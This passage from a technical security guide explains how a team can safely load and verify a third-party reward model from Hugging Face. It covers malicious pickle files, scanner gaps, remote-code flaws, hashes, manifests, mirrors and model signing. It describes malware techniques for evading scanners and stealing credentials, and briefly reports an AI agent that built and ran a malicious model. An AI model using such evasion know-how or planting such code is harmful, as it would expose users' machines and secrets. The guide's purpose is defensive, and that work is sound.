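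Casey and colleagues also loaded 12,973 models inside a container and recorded which functions and system calls they used. They found 14 malicious files. Nine opened a connection that would let an outsider control the machine, while the other five did harmless things such as opening a web page.

More recent figures are sparse. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the hub's public model repositories, or 7%, contained GGUF files in November 2026. That figure doesn't show how the rest divide between pickle and safetensors. Pickle's share has probably fallen since 2024, since many developers were already switching away from it, but the old files are still on the hub. Neither of the 2024 teams counted reward models separately.

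### What the scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and checks pickle files for suspicious functions. According to JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the site labels suspicious models as unsafe but still lets people download them. People who use a training script to fetch a model by name don't see the label.

The hub's scanner had flagged only 38% of the 13,466 files that Casey and colleagues classified as unsafe. Many of the unflagged files were in formats that the scanner doesn't cover, but it also didn't flag 40% of the pickle-based files. These figures count files in risky formats rather than missed attacks, and nearly all the files were harmless.

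Flagging more files isn't an easy remedy. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of `getattr`, a Python function that attackers can misuse, in models' pickle files, but no malicious use among them. Users will learn to ignore a scanner that raises an alarm for every use.

In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that the hub's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. Both files used an unusual form of compression, and their pickle instructions broke off shortly after the malicious part. The scanner checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python runs each instruction as it reaches it. In a test with a deliberately damaged file, the scanner reported an error but no dangerous function, and the file's code ran before loading failed.

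PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open the two models because of their compression. ReversingLabs thought they were more likely a test of the technique than a finished attack. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and improved its scanner.

The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 did work with the standard function. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* explains that the model's file used an old PyTorch container format that the scanners couldn't read. They returned either "No issue" or "Queued", although the file contained the malicious command in plain text. It is unknown how many of the 108 downloaded copies were loaded.

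Scanners check for known dangers, so they can miss malicious files that they can't read or that use a function missing from their list. Restricted loading permits only known harmless functions. With a current version of PyTorch, it should therefore block these files even if a scanner misses them, so a clean scan is not a reason to turn it off.

### Why a reward model may need its own code

Suppose Lab A had trained `rm-8b` to rate helpfulness and safety separately, then combine them with weights that depend on the prompt. Transformers has no built-in class for this scoring layer. Lab A could write one in Python, put the file in the repository and point to it with an `auto_map` entry in `config.json`.

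By default, Transformers raises an error instead of running custom Python code from a model repository. The error message includes instructions to inspect the code and pass `trust_remote_code=True`. A user who only wants the script to work can copy the setting without inspecting the code. Python then runs the code when the library imports it, before the model exists, so storing the weights in safetensors doesn't prevent it from running.

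Many reward models, such as Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, don't need custom code from their repositories. Models need it when they produce several ratings, combine ratings in an unusual way or use a new architecture. Nobody seems to have counted how many public reward models need custom code, but a team can easily check a particular one by looking for Python files in its repository and `auto_map` in its configuration.

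If only the scoring layer is custom, the team can often avoid remote code by writing its own class, perhaps a few dozen lines long, and loading Lab A's safetensors weights into it. It then has to check on known examples that its version gives the same scores as Lab A's. This is worth the extra work in a long project, because later changes to Lab A's Python files can't run on the team's machine.

### Code that ran before the weights

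The fake Llama model that JFrog discovered in November 2026 relied on this setting. According to ThreatRoundup, its `config.json` directed the library to the attacker's Python files. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code=True` ran those files before the library read any weights. The repository also contained the same malicious code in two pickle files, which PyTorch 2.6 and later block by default. A chat template in the repository tried to break out of the program rendering it. Transformers would have stopped that attempt because it runs templates in a sandbox, but some inference servers don't use one.

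The code collected credentials for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of machines, and environment variables, where many teams keep passwords and access tokens. It then uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Training clusters' firewalls often allow connections to Hugging Face, and those that do would have let this traffic through.

An AI agent had built the model and was the first to run it, 14 seconds after the upload. That run published the agent's own API key and database password. The account's second fake had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. JFrog found no stolen data from real victims.

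### Library flaws that bypassed the setting

Turning remote code off protects a team only if the library enforces the setting. In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that let a model repository run code despite the setting. The flaws were in Transformers and in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with the `kernels` package | 5.3.0 |
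| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers before 5.5.0 | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804, CVE-2026-44513 | diffusers before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |

**CVE-2026-4372** matters most for reward models because it was in the ordinary loading process. According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, Transformers copied every entry from `config.json` into its internal settings, including private ones. One private setting could name a second repository with optimised code for part of the network. If the `kernels` package was installed, Transformers downloaded and ran that code without checking whether the user had allowed remote code.

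Pinning the model to a commit would not have been enough protection. The pin fixes the `config.json`, but the entry could refer to the second repository without a fixed version, so that repository's owner could have replaced harmless code with malicious code later. Downloading the model to a local folder first would not have helped either if the machine could still reach the hub.

Sources disagree on which versions are affected. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security traces the vulnerable code to version 4.56.0, released in August 2025. The difference doesn't matter to a team that can upgrade.

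Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions before the fix in March 2026. That figure greatly overstates the exposure, because the attack also required `kernels`, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, and because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. The slow uptake of the fix is more worrying, since vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months later.

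GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in the Transformers code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. The code took the remote-code setting from the downloaded `config.json` and used it for a nested part of the model, even if the user had turned remote code off. `config.json` also determines which kind of model the library builds, so an attacker might have been able to exploit the flaw by labeling a supposed reward model as LightGlue.

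*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces the diffusers flaws to a check in the wrong place. The library looked for custom code while downloading a model but decided which code to run in a later, separate step. In one case, the check missed a Python file that the later step accepted. In another, an attacker could change the repository between two requests about 0.3 seconds apart. Pinning a full commit hash would have prevented this, because both requests would have fetched the same version.

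Teams that score only text don't normally need diffusers, but Zaban and Shani also found a similar timing problem in Transformers, which affects users who have allowed remote code. In some cases the library can check one version of the Python file and then fetch a newer one. It prints a warning but runs the newer file anyway. This is another reason to pin the code as well as the weights.

A less serious flaw affects Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) explains that the library can save a repository's custom text-generation code in the local cache before the user has agreed to run it. The library still doesn't run the code without permission, so finding such a file in the cache doesn't prove that anyone ran it.

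### Loading `lab-a/rm-8b`

The best option for the second team is to use safetensors with remote code off and current versions of PyTorch and Transformers. It can also leave all other kinds of file on the hub:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification

folder = snapshot_download("lab-a/rm-8b", revision=PIN,
    allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json", "*.jinja"])

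model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    folder, num_labels=1, use_safetensors=True, trust_remote_code=False)
```

The list of patterns keeps pickle and Python files out of the download. With `use_safetensors=True`, loading fails if there are no safetensors weights, instead of silently falling back on a pickle file. The team should also search its training framework's settings and sample scripts for `trust_remote_code`, because setting it to `True` there has the same effect as setting it in the team's own code.

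If the reward model needs remote code and the team can't replace it with a class of its own, someone has to read every Python file at the pinned commit. A scoring layer rarely needs to open a network connection, start another program or read environment variables, so the team should ask Lab A to explain any code that does. The reviewer should also follow imports into other files and be suspicious of long encoded strings, which can hide a program. After the review, the team pins the exact version it read.

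Reading the code reduces the risk but can miss a well-hidden attack, so the reward model should run on a separate machine or in a separate container. It only needs to receive prompts and answers and return scores. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) recommends keeping long-lived credentials off machines that load models and restricting their outbound connections. A security officer quoted in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) also favours these "unglamorous" defences, along with separating networks.

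The November attack shows that the restriction has to cover Hugging Face itself, because an attacker can upload stolen data there. ThreatRoundup advises blocking uploads at the proxy, the server that relays a network's outside traffic, while still allowing downloads. For a reward model already on disk, cutting off internet access altogether is simpler.

### Converting a pickle file

If Lab A published its weights only in pickle, the team should first ask for a safetensors version. If there is none, it can make one on a temporary virtual machine with no passwords, no access tokens and no shared folders. The team copies the pickle file onto the machine, disconnects it from the network and runs a short program:

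```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("pytorch_model.bin", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
weights = {name: w.contiguous().clone() for name, w in weights.items()}
save_file(weights, "model.safetensors", metadata={"format": "pt"})
```

Converting the 16 GB model doesn't require a graphics processor, but it takes a lot of memory because the program briefly holds two copies of the weights. If the checkpoint is split into several files, the team converts each one and needs a new index that matches the new file names.

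If the restricted mode rejects the file, the team should keep the mode on while they find out which function caused the error and ask Lab A why the file needs it. The cause may only be leftover training settings, but a finished reward model should contain little more than named blocks of numbers.

Only the new safetensors file should leave the virtual machine, which the team then deletes. Even if malicious code ran during the conversion, it had no credentials to steal and no connection to send data over. It could still have changed the weights in the new file, but whoever wrote the pickle file could have put bad weights in it from the start.

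The training job can then load the converted model without running code from the repository, but its weights can still produce manipulated scores. A reviewer can read remote code to see how it calculates a score, and could spot a line of Python that adds a bonus for answers about a particular bank. If the bonus were instead encoded in the model's billions of weights, reading the file would not reveal it.

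## Comparing file hashes and keeping a trusted copy

To check whether its copy of `lab-a/rm-8b` is the one Lab A published, the second team computes the SHA-256 hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the expected hash. If the hashes match, the team can treat the downloaded file as identical to the file that the expected hash was computed from, because nobody has published a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. Changing even one of the 8 billion weights produces a completely different hash.

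An attacker who replaces a weight file can also post the new file's hash next to the download, so the hashes will match when the team compares them. The team therefore needs to get the expected hash from a place the attacker doesn't control.

### Four places to get the expected hash

| Source of the expected hash | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's page on the hub | damage during the download, edits to the local cache | an upload with a stolen token, a change by an intruder in the hub |
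| Lab A's paper or website | changes since Lab A published the hash | changes by someone who also controls the website |
| The team's own earlier download | changes since that download | changes before it |
| Another team's copy | files altered for one recipient only | changes that reached both teams |

The hub's page is the most convenient source for a checkpoint's hash but also the weakest, because anyone who replaces the file there also changes the displayed hash. A hash printed in a paper is much better evidence, since an attacker would find it hard to change a published paper unnoticed. The reliability of a hash on a lab's website depends on how separate access to the site is from access to the hub account. If a student keeps the passwords for both on the same laptop, someone who steals it could change both the checkpoint and the hash on the website.

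If the paper prints no hashes, the team can ask its authors for them. The authors should hash the files on the machine where they trained the model, because hashing a copy of `rm-8b` downloaded from the hub would only confirm what the hub is serving today.

Keeping an earlier download takes only disk space. Another team's copy is most useful if that team downloaded it long ago and from a different source, because two teams that recently used the same server may both have the altered file.

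A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because Lab A may have corrected its template. The team should first check that both hashes refer to the same commit, then ask Lab A about any remaining difference.

### What Hugging Face's client checks

The local cache names each file in the `blobs` folder after the hub's hash for it, according to Hugging Face. The hash is SHA-256 for weight files and Git's SHA-1 for small files. The team can hash a weight file and compare the result with its name, even offline. This detects damage from a failing disk or a careless edit, but an attacker who can write to the cache could defeat the check by storing an altered file under its own correct hash and redirecting the link in `snapshots` to it. On Windows machines without symbolic links, the cache doesn't use `blobs`, so the file names contain no hashes.

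In the source code of Hugging Face's client, including recent versions, the "consistency check" at the end of an ordinary download looks only at the file's size, not its hash. An altered file of the same size would therefore pass.

Hugging Face provides a separate command for comparing hashes, `hf cache verify`, which it describes in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*:

```bash
hf cache verify lab-a/rm-8b --fail-on-extra-files \
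    --revision 5d0c3f7a91be4826c7f0a2d4e8b16395fa7c0e12
```

The command compares the local files with the hub's checksums for that commit. If any differ, it lists them and exits with an error code, so a script can stop before training starts. Without `--revision`, it checks `main` instead of the pinned version. The `--local-dir` option makes it check an ordinary folder instead of the cache.

By default, missing and extra files only cause warnings. The `--fail-on-missing-files` option turns missing files into errors, but it would also reject a download if the team had deliberately left out pickle and Python files.

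The command gets all its expected values from the hub, so if a thief uses Lab A's token to upload a new chat template and the team downloads that version, all the checksums will match.

### Integrity in Xet storage

Hugging Face's newer storage system, Xet, splits large files into chunks so that it can store repeated content once. *XET* (Denis, 2026), a draft specification, gives a target size of 64 KiB per chunk, which would divide Lab A's 16 GB into roughly 240,000 chunks. The system hashes each chunk with a function called BLAKE3, then combines these hashes in a tree to get one hash for the file. Reversing the 8 kilobytes of weights in the last layer would normally change one or two chunks, and therefore the hash of the whole file.

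A client could therefore detect a single substituted chunk. But Denis only recommends that clients verify hashes "when possible". Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* gives the expected length of each decompressed piece for validation, but its download steps include no hash check. It is unclear whether Hugging Face's own client checks the hashes anyway. Xet also has several open-source implementations, according to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026), and they may not all behave alike. Either way, the team should compare the file hashes itself.

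A Xet file hash has 64 hexadecimal digits, like a SHA-256 hash, but the two values differ for the same file. Anyone who compares one with the other will wrongly conclude that the file has changed. Xet can store the file's SHA-256 hash separately, as metadata.

### Mirrors

A mirror is another server that offers copies of the hub's files. *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, a manual page for the language-processing library MindNLP, suggests mirrors for users who can't always reach Hugging Face. Users switch to a mirror by setting the environment variable `HF_ENDPOINT` to its address.

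An old version of Hugging Face's *Environment variables* says that this variable sets the hub's address and is meant for organisations with a private hub. *huggingface-hub的几个bug的解决方案记录*, a Chinese-language post by the operator of the public mirror hf-mirror.com, reports that Hugging Face later ended its private-hub experiment and stopped promoting the variable, but said that it still worked. Hugging Face's download functions also accept the address as an argument, `endpoint`, so a mirror can be in use even if nobody has set the variable. The team should search its code for both.

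When a team switches to a mirror, the same server supplies the files and their hashes. If the mirror's operator or an intruder alters `model-00004-of-00004.safetensors`, they can change its hash too. A match then shows only that the file arrived as the mirror sent it, even if the team has pinned a commit.

The team can still use a mirror for the 16 GB of weights if it gets the hashes from the hub itself:

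```bash
HF_ENDPOINT=https://huggingface.co hf cache verify lab-a/rm-8b \
    --revision 5d0c3f7a91be4826c7f0a2d4e8b16395fa7c0e12
```

This request transfers only a short list of files and hashes, so it works over a slow connection. If the team can't reach the hub at all, a colleague in another country can send the list.

None of the incidents described so far involved a mirror. But the client may send the team's access token to the mirror with its requests, so any token the team uses with a mirror shouldn't be able to upload files.

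### A manifest for `lab-a/rm-8b`

A manifest lists every file in a checkpoint with its hash. In this example, Lab A uses a custom scoring layer, so the repository also contains a Python file, `scoring.py`. The team has reviewed the code and downloaded the pinned commit to a folder called `rm-8b`. On Linux, these commands write the manifest:

```bash
cd rm-8b
find -L . -type f ! -path "./.cache/*" -print0 \
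    | LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum > ../rm-8b.sha256
```

They skip the `.cache` folder, where the client keeps notes about the download. The result, with invented hashes shortened to 12 digits, looks like this:

```
9c41e07ab2d8  ./chat_template.jinja
41b7f0d2c96e  ./config.json
d3068fa51be7  ./model-00001-of-00004.safetensors
70e2c94b8a1f  ./model-00002-of-00004.safetensors
b85d1630ef4c  ./model-00003-of-00004.safetensors
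2fa97c0e63d5  ./model-00004-of-00004.safetensors
c6140bd97e32  ./model.safetensors.index.json
08f3ea5dc7b9  ./scoring.py
5b9e27d1a460  ./special_tokens_map.json
e17c4a80f3d6  ./tokenizer.json
a4d80b6f125e  ./tokenizer_config.json
```

The model card isn't in the folder, because the loader doesn't use it and Lab A may correct it at any time. If `config.json` pointed to code in a second repository, the team would have to add that code too.

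Hashing 16 GB takes 32 seconds at 500 MB per second, a cautious estimate for one processor core. Processors with special instructions for SHA-256 can be about three times as fast. Reading the files may take longer than hashing them, since a network drive that delivers 100 MB per second needs 160 seconds to read 16 GB. Both times are short compared with a training run, so the team can repeat the check before every run.

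Now suppose someone adds a minus sign to the `std` value in `config.json`, which reverses every ranking in a framework that uses it to rescale scores. The team writes a new manifest, `today.sha256`, and compares it with the old one:

```
$ diff rm-8b.sha256 today.sha256
2c2
< 41b7f0d2c96e  ./config.json
---
> e80a35c17d4b  ./config.json
```

All four weight files still match, so a team that checked only the weights would have approved the altered model. This is an easy mistake to make on Hugging Face, because the hub has SHA-256 hashes only for large files. For small files, the team can compare Git's SHA-1 hashes, which it has to compute with `git hash-object config.json`. `sha1sum` gives a different value because Git adds a short header before hashing.

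Comparing two full manifests also reveals added files. `sha256sum --check`, the usual command for verifying a list of hashes, checks only the files on that list. An attacker could add a file named `chat_template.jinja` to a repository that keeps its template in `tokenizer_config.json`. Transformers would then use the new template instead of the old one, and every hash on the list would still match.

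The manifest also has a hash, the 64 hexadecimal digits printed by `sha256sum rm-8b.sha256`. Anyone who knows this hash can check the manifest, then use the manifest to check all eleven files. Lab A could print this one value in its paper. It could also sign the manifest so that users could check who issued it.

### An approved internal copy

Once the files pass its checks, the team no longer needs to download them from the hub. Saraf and Balassiano recommend copying models for sensitive or production use to internal storage, but only after thoroughly scanning and verifying them. An internal copy protects the team from later changes on the hub, deleted accounts and network failures. Like a pin, it also preserves any tampering that happened before the copy was made.

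The local cache is a poor place for the trusted copy. According to Hugging Face, the command `hf cache prune` deletes every cached version that no branch or tag points to. A download pinned to a commit hash doesn't create such a pointer, so someone freeing disk space could delete the version the team approved.

A better arrangement is a separate store with one folder for each approved version, named after its commit hash. For example:

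```
/models/lab-a/rm-8b/5d0c3f7a91be4826c7f0a2d4e8b16395fa7c0e12/
```

One person downloads the files to a temporary folder, runs the checks and writes the manifest. A second person obtains the expected hashes independently, compares them and approves the version. An administrator, or a program acting for one, copies the files into the store only after this approval. Researchers and training jobs can read the store but not write to it. Nobody edits an approved folder. Any correction, even of a typing error in the template, goes into a new folder with its own manifest and approval.

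The team should keep the manifest separate from the weights, for instance in the Git repository with its training code, where colleagues review every change. If the manifest were in the same folder as the weights, anyone who gained write access could replace both, and so could a dishonest mirror operator.

The job should also check the files it is about to load. If it hashes the copy in the store and then loads another copy from a shared scratch disk, someone could alter the second copy and the check would still pass.

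Larger organisations may prefer an internal server. Pulp's *hf cli integration* explains how to point `HF_ENDPOINT` at a server running Pulp, a program for managing software repositories, so that existing scripts load models from there. The examples use an unencrypted `http` address, which would let anyone who controls the network between the two machines change the files in transit. The team should use `https` instead. It should also check whether the server fetches missing models from the public hub on request. If it does, a model's presence on the server doesn't mean that anyone has approved it.

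### What to record for each training run

Suppose Lab A announces in March that someone altered `rm-8b` for nine days in January. The second team then needs to know which of its policies it trained on the altered version, and a log entry for each run can answer this within minutes:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name | `lab-a/rm-8b` | all runs that used a compromised account's model |
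| Commit hash | `5d0c3f7a…` | runs on one published version |
| Manifest hash | `b27e91c4…` | runs on exactly the same files, including any local changes |
| Download address | `https://huggingface.co` | runs whose files came from a certain mirror |
| Library versions | Transformers, PyTorch, TRL | runs on versions with a known flaw |

If someone edits `config.json` in a local copy, the manifest hash changes but the commit hash in the training script stays the same. The job should therefore compute the manifest hash from the files when it starts. If it copies the hash from a settings file instead, the log will record what the team meant to load, which may differ from what the job loaded.

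Hugging Face's `hf env` command prints the hub's address and the versions of its client, Python and PyTorch. It shows where the access token is stored but not the token itself. The sample output doesn't list Transformers or TRL, so the team should also save the output of `pip freeze`, which lists the installed Python packages.

The team should send these entries to a log that training jobs can add to but not rewrite. Otherwise hostile code in a model file could alter the record of its own run.

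### Bills of materials

A company with dozens of projects needs a standard format for this information, such as a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX has had a section for AI since version 3.0 (2024).

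An entry for `rm-8b` could give its name, its supplier, its commit hash as the version and the SHA-256 hashes from the manifest. It could also name the chat model that Lab A started from and the preference data it used, which the manifest doesn't show. If someone later finds poisoned pairs in the data, the company can search its bills of materials for every reward model trained on that dataset.

Governments have begun to ask for more detail in these lists. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a draft update of its minimum elements for software bills of materials, which added a hash for each component. That year, the G7's cybersecurity working group also set out a shared vision of bills of materials for AI. Neither document requires Lab A to publish a bill of materials for its reward model.

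A bill of materials that comes with a download is no more trustworthy than the hashes on the same page, because an attacker can upload an altered model with a matching bill. The second team should create its own bill from the approved copy, and treat Lab A's statements about the base model and training data as claims that hashes can't confirm.

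## Signing a checkpoint and verifying the signature

If Lab A prints the hash of its manifest in a paper, the second team can use it to check one version of `rm-8b`. The next version has a different hash, so Lab A has to publish that one too, somewhere an attacker can't change it. A digital signature avoids this repetition.

Lab A creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. A signing program uses the private key to compute a short value, called the signature, from the manifest. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the manifest. An attacker who changes a weight has to change the manifest too, and can't compute a valid signature for the new manifest without the private key. The weights, manifest and signature can therefore come from a mirror that the team doesn't trust. The team only needs the right public key, which also works for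 later versions.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), concludes that signing completely removes the risk of a distributor altering a model. This is true if users verify the signature on every download, but a dishonest hub can still withhold the signature or deliver an older signed version.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers all of a model's files. For `rm-8b`, the signing program takes four steps:

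1. It hashes every file, for example with SHA-256.
2. It lists the paths and hashes in a manifest with a fixed layout.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in one small file, `model.sig`.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the layers of that file:

```
Sigstore bundle
├─ verification material: a public key, or a certificate and log entry
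└─ envelope
   ├─ statement: the manifest
   └─ signature over the statement
```

To verify the model, a user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the weights.

Red Hat points out that if each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine signed files from different versions. For example, they could pair Lab A's current weights with its tokenizer from a year ago. Every signature would be valid, but the scores might be meaningless. One signature over the whole list of files prevents this.

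At the speed assumed earlier for `rm-8b`, hashing a 1 TB model would take 33 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that publishers also have to hash and sign a model again each time they fine-tune or compress it, and proposes moving the work to GPUs.

### Keys, certificates and identities

The simplest option is a bare key pair. Lab A has to protect the private key for as long as people rely on it, and users have to get the public key from a reliable source. Lab A can keep the private key in a hardware device so that a thief can't copy it from a laptop.

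A certificate links a key to a name. If a certificate authority issues the certificates, a team that trusts the authority doesn't have to collect every publisher's key separately. Lab A can also issue a certificate to itself, but this is no better evidence of who holds the key than the bare key is.

The project recommends a third option, Sigstore, a set of open-source tools and services that replaces the long-lived key with a login:

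1. Someone at Lab A starts the signing program and logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links a new key to that account's identity, such as an email address. It is valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
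5. The program stores the certificate and a proof of the log entry in the bundle.

Users can verify the model even after the certificate has expired, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The log entry shows when Lab A signed the model, so users can tell the certificate was valid then.

An automated workflow can also sign a checkpoint. On GitHub, the workflow's identity is the web address of its file, including the branch. A user who expects that identity would reject a checkpoint that an employee signed with a personal account.

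### From version 1.0 to the current release

Google proposed signing models with Sigstore in October 2023. It argued that a model like PoisonGPT would then either fail verification or be traceable to its signer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of the `model-signing` program on 4 April 2025. The specification followed on 25 June.

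In OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), project lead Mihai Maruseac gives two reasons for writing a separate specification. Version 1.0 caused compatibility problems for some early adopters who had used a test format. The existing tools were also all in Python, and a specification lets developers write compatible tools in languages such as Go or Rust.

Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025) lists version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, as the latest and still classifies the package as alpha software. In July 2026 Maruseac said version 1.2 would come soon. Red Hat maintains its own preview build, *rh-model-signing*, which can also sign container images. PyPI (2026) dates version 1.0.1 of the Red Hat build to 27 April 2026.

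### Signing and verifying `lab-a/rm-8b`

CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. Lab A therefore signs on the training machine as soon as the run ends:

```bash
pip install model-signing
model_signing sign rm-8b --signature model.sig
```

When the program prompts for a login, the release manager uses the Google account `release@lab-a.example` (an invented address). Lab A uploads `model.sig` with the other files. It also publishes the address and the login provider in its paper and on its website.

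The second team downloads the pinned commit to a folder and runs:

```bash
cd rm-8b
model_signing verify sigstore \
    --signature model.sig --ignore-paths .cache \
    --identity release@lab-a.example \
    --identity_provider https://accounts.google.com .
```

The command needs the provider as well as the address, because another login service might confirm the same address for a different person. The outcome depends on what the team received:

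| Download | Signature fits the manifest | Signer is the expected one | Files match the manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's original | yes | yes | yes | succeeds |
| One weight file changed | yes | yes | no | fails |
| Weight file and manifest changed | no | – | yes | fails |
| `chat_template.jinja` added | yes | yes | no | fails |
| Altered model, signed by a stranger | yes | no | yes | fails |

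If someone reverses the last layer in `model-00004-of-00004.safetensors`, the file's new hash no longer matches the signed one. In a similar demonstration, Red Hat signed a copy of an IBM Granite model and then deleted its `config.json`, and verification failed with a signature mismatch.

NVIDIA's *Signing Agent Skills*, a manual page on signing add-ons for AI agents, describes an option, `--ignore-unsigned-files`, that permits unsigned files. NVIDIA advises against using it in production without a documented reason. With a reward model, the option would let an attacker add a chat template that replaces the signed one.

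Anyone can sign an altered copy of `rm-8b` with their own account, and the signature will be mathematically valid. Verifiers can detect the fraud only by comparing the signer's address with `release@lab-a.example`. A script that checks only that the signature is valid would accept the altered copy, and so would a team that copied the expected address from the attacker's model card.

Verification can also fail for a harmless reason: the team may have left pickle files, Python files or the model card out of the download, although the manifest lists them. CoSAI notes that a list of separate hashes lets a team check only the files it uses, but Red Hat's test suggests that the program treats a missing file as a mismatch. The team can download everything, verify the folder without loading anything from it, and then copy only the files it needs to its internal store.

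The extra time is modest for a model of this size. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured how much time hashing adds in a system that runs models on clusters. Hashing in a separate pass after the download added 7.0% to the download time for a 14 GB model and 53.4% for a 140 GB model, which was too large to stay in memory and had to be read from disk again. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% in both cases.

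### Which models have signatures

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and marks their pages with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature can't reveal a change made earlier in the company's process. Users following its instructions download the verification certificate from an NGC server. An intruder who controlled both the models and that server could replace the certificate too, so a team should keep a copy from an earlier download.

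IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the signatures on the company's Granite language models. Users must check that the signer is `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, an identity confirmed by IBM's own login service. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in incompatible ways.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic method, a Kaggle prototype that signs each model during upload using the uploader's identity on the hub. In the 2026 podcast, Maruseac says Kaggle's upload library signs models and its servers verify them, but gives no figures for how many models have signatures.

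Publishers don't have to learn anything new to use Kaggle's method, which could help it spread. But the method depends on the hub's own accounts. Someone who steals Lab A's account and uploads an altered `rm-8b` gets a valid signature in Lab A's name, and an intruder who controls the hub's login service could sign as anyone. The signature mainly protects users against changes after the upload, for instance on a mirror.

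Hugging Face appears to have no built-in support for OpenSSF signatures. Sigstore named it as a candidate when version 1.0 came out, and in July 2026 Maruseac still listed adoption by hubs among the remaining work. Lab A can sign anyway, because `model.sig` is an ordinary file that it can upload to any repository and users can check on their own machines.

None of these sources mentions a signed reward model. NVIDIA's policy would cover any that it publishes in NGC, but not necessarily copies on other hubs. In early 2025, the main files of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 included no signature, though that was before version 1.0. For now, a team that picks a public reward model will probably find no signature and need to rely on hashes from the publisher.

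### Signed commits on Hugging Face

Hugging Face does support an older kind of signature, on Git commits. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted how often publishers used signatures in 2023:

| Registry | What publishers sign | Share with a signature | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
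| Docker Hub (containers) | image versions | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

In a count of freely accessible Hugging Face repositories with at least five commits, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. These criteria excluded most of the hub's small or abandoned models.

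Maven Central's share is high because it requires signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that such rules had a large effect on signing, while famous attacks, such as the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, had no visible effect. The main hurdle was getting publishers to start signing. On the three registries without a requirement, publishers were about 40 times as likely to sign a package if it already had a signature. This suggests that a hub could achieve more by requiring or automating signatures than by warning publishers about attacks.

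Even a commit with a valid signature would give the second team limited assurance. Hugging Face shows whether a signature is valid but doesn't publish the signers' public keys, and it declined to share them with the researchers. Users therefore have to rely on the hub's own check, which is no help if an intruder controls the hub.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also point out that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in one repository, so users can rely on a signature only for the changes in its own commit. A Git signature does cover the full list of files, but the signer may have checked only their own edit. If someone then adds an unsigned commit, `main` moves to a version that nobody has signed.

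There seems to be no newer count for Hugging Face, and the 2023 figures predate OpenSSF's format. The closest recent comparison is *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025), which found valid signatures on 9.65% of 399,520 commits that people pushed from their own machines. The share is 33% in the full sample, which includes bots' commits and those made through GitHub's website, where GitHub signs automatically.

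### Records of how a model was trained

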